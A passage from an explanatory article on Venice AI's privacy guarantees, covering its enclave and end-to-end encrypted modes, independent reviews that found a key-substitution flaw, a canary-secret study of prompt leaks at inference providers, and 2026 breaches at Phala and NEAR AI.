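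Voorhees's prediction that AI companies would sell conversations has not come true so far. OpenAI earns money from what people type by selling advertising space, and users have to take its word that the text stays inside the company.

Governments obtain AI conversations, as Voorhees said they would. The known cases involve individual suspects, and the published numbers are tiny compared with the number of users. His warning is sound for someone the police already have reason to investigate. His larger fear, of a state that reads everyone's thoughts, is still a prediction, though the searchable archives such a state would need already exist.

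## Encrypted modes and outside audits in 2026

Venice's original design required users to trust that its proxy and GPU hosts kept no records. This is hard to prove because a company has nothing it can hand over to show that no records exist. Even an inspector who searched every server Venice uses could not tell what those servers would record later. When Voorhees appeared on The Chopping Block, a cryptocurrency podcast, the hosts described "provable privacy" in their show notes as a "Sisyphean technical challenge".

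On 19 March 2026, Venice's partners announced two new modes meant to get around this problem. Both run the model in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read. The companies NEAR AI and Phala supply the enclaves. The hardware can sign an attestation, a certificate identifying the code the enclave is running. If that code is public and contains nothing that saves prompts, the attestation is evidence that nobody saved them. Voorhees said in NEAR AI's announcement that this made Venice's founding conviction "cryptographically verifiable".

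In TEE mode, the prompt still reaches Venice as readable text before it enters the enclave. In the stronger mode, end-to-end encryption (E2EE), the user's device encrypts the prompt first, and Venice relays text it cannot read. Venice's partner Phala (2026) wrote of both modes together that neither its node operators nor Venice could see a user's prompts, which is wrong about Venice in TEE mode.

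### The medical question in E2EE mode

Suppose the woman who asked about taking lithium in pregnancy sends her question in E2EE mode. Her device follows a procedure that Venice describes for developers in Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models*:

1. The device creates a pair of keys for the session, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it can give to anyone.
2. It asks Venice for the enclave's attestation and includes a fresh random number. The response contains the enclave's public key, the signed certificate and the same number, which helps to rule out an old certificate.
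3. The device checks the number and the certificate. It also checks that the enclave is not in debug mode, which would let someone inspect it.
4. It encrypts her question so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it.
5. It sends Venice the encrypted question along with its own public key, and Venice relays both.
6. The enclave decrypts the question, the model runs, and the enclave encrypts the answer to the public key that came with the request.
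7. Venice relays the encrypted answer, and her device decrypts it with its private key.

The encryption uses the Diffie–Hellman method on the same elliptic curve as Bitcoin. The enclave has a secret number *b* and publishes *bG*, where *G* is a fixed point on the curve. For each message, the device picks a new secret number *a* and sends *aG* with the encrypted text. The device computes *a(bG)* and the enclave computes *b(aG)*, which are the same point, and both derive the encryption key from it. Venice can see *aG* and *bG*, but there is no known practical way to compute the shared point from them on today's computers.

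All this depends on the third step, because a question encrypted to the wrong key is unprotected. Venice tells developers to examine Intel's signed certificate themselves and not just trust the "verified" result its server returns, but its sample code checks only that result and the random number. A developer who copies the code is trusting Venice about whose key it is, which E2EE was supposed to make unnecessary. People who use Venice's website have a similar problem, since Venice also delivers the software that does the checking.

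The sample code also fails to encrypt the model's earlier answers, although it encrypts the user's messages and any standing instructions. Because a device resends the whole conversation with each new question, an app built on this code would apparently send those answers to Venice in readable form. It is unclear whether Venice's own app does this.

The woman also loses some features with E2EE. Web search is off, because a search would reveal what she was asking, so the model can't look up current guidance on lithium. She can't upload her hospital letter, though she could paste in the text. Memory and summaries don't work either. Some models can still call outside tools, but the descriptions of those tools are sent unencrypted. Venice still receives the same metadata as before.

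### What Bednar could and couldn't verify

Juraj Bednar, a Slovak developer, wrote an open-source program that encrypts requests to Venice on the user's machine. In August 2026 he spent a few days testing what the attestations on Venice's E2EE route through Phala prove. His main finding, reported in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, is that the encryption ends earlier than the name "end-to-end" suggests.

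The user's device encrypts the question for Phala's gateway, an enclave that receives requests but does not run the model. The gateway decrypts the question and sends it over a new encrypted connection to a router, which passes it to the GPU machine. The user's device checks only the gateway. The gateway's software then checks the next machine, and the user can rely on that check to the extent that the attestation covers the gateway's software.

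| Part of the route | What Bednar found evidence for | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Phala's gateway | A genuine Intel enclave holds the key that the user encrypts to | Exactly which program is running, whether an administrator can log in, and whether error logs contain parts of failed requests |
| Router | It is also an enclave, and its attestation checks out | Phala's gateway would record a failed check but send the question anyway |
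| GPU machine | The processor is a genuine NVIDIA chip | Which software runs the model, and whether it logs prompts |

Phala's gateway assembles its software each time it starts, partly from stored files that the attestation does not cover, so Bednar could confirm the assembly instructions but not the finished program. He considered the possible administrator login and the unmeasured software on the GPU machine more serious for confidentiality. Either could let someone at Phala read the woman's question, though he did not find that anyone had done so.

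Bednar concluded that the attestation proves less than the phrase "private inference" suggests, but still provides "substantially more evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log". That seems right, because an ordinary promise gives an outsider almost nothing to test, while Bednar could name the particular settings that Phala needed to change.

### A flaw in how answers return

Bednar was more confident about Venice than about Phala. Juraj (2026) wrote on the social network Nostr on 6 August that "Venice as a company genuinely cannot read your prompts". In November, a security researcher known as KTibow reported a flaw that undermines this assurance.

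The user's device sends a public key that the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. The flaw, as Miller explains, is that this key travels outside the encryption and passes through Venice's server on every request. A dishonest employee, or an intruder who took over the server, could substitute their own key and read the answer. An answer about the risks of lithium in pregnancy, for example, would also reveal most of the question. KTibow argued that the weakness could expose the rest of the conversation as well, and that Phala could also exploit it.

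Exploiting the flaw would require tampering with a request, whereas in Private mode Venice's proxy already handles the readable text. E2EE therefore still protects against an employee who looks at passing traffic or a log that accidentally captures too much. It does not reliably protect users if Venice decides to tamper with requests or a government forces it to. Voorhees calls the state the most powerful adversary anyone might face, so this is a serious shortcoming by his own standard.

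Nobody has shown that Venice or an intruder read users' answers this way. Venice is not known to have replied to KTibow or fixed the flaw by early December 2026. A fix looks feasible, since Venice could tie the return key to the encrypted request so that its own server could not change the key unnoticed. NEAR AI designed the current format, and Phala keeps it only as a legacy option.

Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, two by Bednar and one by Miller himself, had missed the problem. KTibow could examine the code because it was public, but the earlier reviews had given people false reassurance. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underneath these services, a 2025 review by the firm zkSecurity of dstack, the framework that both Phala and NEAR AI use. He also knows of no private-inference company that offers a bug bounty (payment for reporting flaws)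 for this software.

### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Bednar and KTibow studied possible failures on Venice's route. The security company Dragos tested whether AI services more widely were leaking prompts. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results in November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). The experiment placed traceable fake secrets in about two million prompts.

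Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026. Each contained a unique web link and fake login keys for Amazon's cloud service. Nobody could learn a link or key except from its prompt, so anyone who used one had either seen that prompt or gotten the link or key from someone who had.

Intruders had breached three inference companies, the first starting in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief took every one of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent during a few short periods in late October. Some of those keys were in requests that the company had rejected before a model ran, so the thief was probably copying prompts as they arrived. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero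 data retention (ZDR) flag.

"A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. These thieves did not need the company to store anything. Voorhees's rule of never collecting data would have protected older conversations, but not those that passed through while the thieves were watching, which could be months of traffic. Encrypting prompts to an enclave should help more, because a thief who copied them on arrival couldn't read them.

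Other leaks happened without a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for resold access to AI models recorded the prompts passing through their machines. One seller, on a home connection in France, tried passwords from two of the prompts. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those with a ZDR or "no data collection" setting. The lab also received prompts sent to American companies that host its models.

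MiniMax, one of the outside providers in Venice's Anonymous mode, later said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said it had disabled the function on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the recorded links and found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. Removing a Venice user's name from a prompt would not have hidden a private link in it from an automatic scanner.

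OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference companies, acted on the study within days. It said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, notified potentially affected customers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (access points for particular models), some as a precaution. It will require further checks before restoring that status to any of them, and it is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually. The study found no breach of OpenRouter.

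It is unknown whether Dragos sent any of its prompts through Venice. It did not name the three breached companies, so the study is not evidence for or against Venice. But Venice's Private mode relies on the same kind of ZDR promise, and the study showed that such promises can fail for months without the provider noticing.

The method could partly answer the old complaint that nobody can check Venice's no-logging claim. Anyone could send fake secrets through Private mode and see whether someone uses them. If someone did, it would show that something on the route had leaked, but finding no use would prove much less, because a host could store every prompt for years without ever using the secrets.

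### Break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI

Both companies that supply Venice's enclaves had security breaches in 2026, and one of them, Phala, had two. On 1 June, Phala fixed a flaw that had let an attacker alter some customers' enclaves and possibly read secrets stored in their settings, according to its *Security incident notice* (2026).

The second breach became public in November. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, but Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of them. The intruder got in through a monitoring system outside the enclaves and reached a server Phala was running in a developer mode, which bypassed the enclave's protection. Miller argues that the enclave, used properly, should have stopped the theft. Bednar had found in August that the gateway Phala runs for Venice used a development version of its operating system. It is unclear whether this was related to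 the breach.

NEAR AI's breach raises more doubt about the technology, because the enclave was in use. An attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models, to take control of one server. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents running outside the enclaves. NEAR AI has since fixed the flaw on all its servers.

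NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator but not from a vulnerability in software inside the enclave. This is accurate, but it is a much weaker claim than the one NEAR AI made at launch in March, that "nobody, including the infrastructure provider" could see the data. An attestation can show that an enclave is running the expected program even when that program has a security flaw. Volunteers at teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had warned since August that the program's control functions required no password, but they missed the other flaws that let the attacker exploit this.

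The hardware also has limits. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on enclaves by someone who controls the server and can attach a device to its memory. A remote hacker can't easily do that, but the machine's owner might. Phala advertises a global network of hardware providers, so the people with physical access may not work for Phala.

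No public account establishes whether Venice users' prompts passed through the breached servers. NEAR AI said it had contacted affected users directly, but Venice hides its users' identities from the companies that run the models, so any warning to Venice's users would have to come from Venice. It could use its records of accounts, times and models to identify those at risk, but it is not known to have issued a warning.

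These breaches don't show that enclaves are worse than ordinary servers, because three dropped providers are far too few to establish a rate. One of the three was enclave-based, a high share given Miller's note that such companies carry at most 0.5 percent of the text OpenRouter handles. Phala and NEAR AI also published reports on what had gone wrong, while some of the other affected providers had said nothing publicly by late November.

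### Private inference at the large labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are working on the same technology. Both had published papers on private inference before OpenAI announced its test in November. Like Venice's suppliers, the two companies would build on security features in chips from companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. A customer's software could check an attestation before sending a prompt, and outside auditors could examine the evidence later.

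If OpenAI offers this to consumers, Venice will differ less from centralized AI. The woman could ask one of OpenAI's own models about lithium without OpenAI being able to read her question, which Venice's Anonymous mode can't currently offer. She might get a more capable model and stronger privacy from the kind of company Voorhees warned her about.

OpenAI's version is only a test for now, and the questions Bednar and KTibow raised about Venice would apply to it too. OpenAI would also have to let outsiders inspect the code inside the enclave. Otherwise, the attestation could show that the code hadn't changed, but not whether it kept a copy of a user's question.
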